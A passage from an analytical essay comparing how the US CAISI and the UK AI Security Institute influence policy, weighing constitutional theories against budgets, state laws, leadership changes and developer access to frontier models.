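| British advice becomes policy faster | The British clause on AI incidents came about three months after the Hugging Face breach was disclosed; the AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee | Britain's frontier AI bill is still unpublished; the US order on voluntary testing came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement | Right only if ministers want to act, and wrong about directives |
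| British arrangements are easier to reverse | NIST's statutory duty to write an AI risk framework has outlasted two changes of president | Labour kept UK AISI; the Trump administration rewrote CAISI's tasks | Right about federal statutes |
| American influence is easier to see | Colorado and Texas named NIST's documents in law; British advice to ministers is mostly private | CAISI stopped publishing its test reports, while UK AISI continued | Right about statutes, but not about test results |

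CAISI needs many supporters even inside the executive branch. Transformer cites a Politico report naming seven officials who took part in the discussions about Mythos, including the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. A CAISI test result had to compete with the views of all these officials and of outside business leaders.

CAISI can reach several agencies at once through TRAINS, a task force it convenes. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST describes the task force as a group of national security experts from across government who can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback. An expert who has helped run a test is probably more likely to defend its result in their own department.

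How quickly a government acts depends more on what ministers want than the theories suggest. Computer Weekly reported in March that the British government had said frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and a planned "AI Growth Lab" all needed new primary legislation. The government had the votes to pass a frontier AI bill but has not published one. A government with a majority can act quickly or delay for as long as it likes, and an agency that disagrees has few ways to force a decision.

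Even CAISI's supporters in Congress could not easily raise its budget. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the science committee from authorising more than the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The delay comes from the number of people who must agree to a bill, as Moe and Caldwell would expect.

A new administration can change the purpose of American institutions not established by statute without closing them. In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. One of the six new task groups still works on the bias and limitations of generative AI. CAISI renegotiated its testing agreements with Google DeepMind and others to match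 the Commerce Secretary's instructions, and continued testing.

The consortium also shows that American agencies do not always work in the open. FedScoop found that nobody had publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, although hundreds of organisations belonged to it. Outsiders trying to find out whether its members had influenced NIST's guidance would have almost as little evidence as those studying British advice to ministers.

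### What fits badly

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI began with a statute, which the theories do not easily explain. Moe and Caldwell would expect Americans to fight over a detailed law, and supporters did push for one in late 2024, when they had reason to fear a change of president. But the institute already existed by then, because the Commerce Department had been able to set it up without Congress.

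Huber and Shipan's measure would also give a misleading picture of CAISI. Congress has passed no law setting out what the centre must do, so by word count it has complete discretion. But the White House removed its director after four days and stopped it from publishing. When a legislature gives an agency no instructions, the President may control it instead of its experts.

*Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a review of research, identifies five ways in which politicians grant and limit officials' freedom in the United States. Other democracies combine them differently, for example by relying more on reviewing decisions afterwards and less on setting procedures in advance. On this view, Britain's looser statutes don't necessarily give its officials more freedom, since a minister who works with them every day may need fewer written rules.

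Altintas and Marin leave an even bigger gap on the role of American states, which they mention as possible obstacles to national legislation. NIST's guidance became law because states offered other routes, which did not require Congress to agree on a safe harbour or NIST to lobby fifty legislatures.

Boushey and McGrath (2016) point out that most states combine a part-time legislature with a full-time, professional executive. These legislatures often delegate policy because they need to, while Congress and California's legislature can choose when to do so. Lack of time may also explain why some states used text from NIST, a federal agency.

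The AI laws fit this quite well. The two states that named NIST's documents in a defence for companies were Texas, whose legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, and Colorado, whose legislature meets for 120 days a year. California and New York have much more professional legislatures, and their laws instead require developers to explain how they use standards. But the difference could also come from which companies the laws cover. The Texas law and Colorado's 2024 act covered ordinary businesses that use AI, which is what NIST wrote its framework for, while the California and New York laws cover the largest developers. With so few laws, it is hard to tell which explanation matters more.

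### The limits of comparing two countries

The United States and Britain differ in many ways besides their constitutions, and a comparison of two countries can't separate the effects.

The most obvious difference is money. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that UK AISI received a £240 million settlement in 2025 and has about £66 million a year. That is about eight times CAISI's budget by the usual estimate, and almost six times by Transformer's, which also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Either way, UK AISI can hire more testers and produce more results, which would probably give it more influence under any constitution.

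However, the UK institute's budget may be partly a result of the British system. A government that controls Parliament can fund an institute it likes without the separate authorising bill that CAISI's supporters are trying to pass. If so, holding budgets equal in a comparison would remove some of the effect that Moe and Caldwell wanted to explain. But the US government spends far more on many other agencies, so separated powers can't be the only reason CAISI has so little money.

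The leading developers' location matters just as much. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, even a British minister who fully agreed with the institute might have been unable to get it the model. Developers in the United States are easier for the government to reach, but they also employ voters and have powerful lobbyists. The same agency might therefore find it easier to test a model there but harder to persuade the government to restrict it.

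Britain could try to depend less on access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested using UK AISI's expertise and the country's experience in chip design to develop AI verification methods, which check whether AI systems comply with rules. If other governments adopted those methods, the institute might gain influence that does not come from Britain's constitutional arrangements.

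Since November 2023, Britain has had three prime ministers and the United States two presidents. CAISI has had three heads in 2026 alone. Moe and Caldwell's theory is mostly about one party replacing another, but UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office after one Labour prime minister replaced another, and CAISI lost its director and its freedom to publish in the middle of a president's term.

The two cases also affect each other. CAISI and UK AISI have an agreement to share research and model testing. When the White House asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI, the request changed what the institute could tell British ministers. UK AISI's loss of access is therefore not evidence about parliamentary government.

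Researchers could hold the constitution constant by comparing how the same British department treats UK AISI and an older adviser such as the National Cyber Security Centre, or how Congress treats NIST on AI and on facial recognition. They could also compare Britain with Canada and Australia, which, like Britain, have parliamentary governments and depend heavily on American models. A match for the United States would be harder to find, because no other democracy with a president and a separately elected legislature is home to so many of the leading developers.
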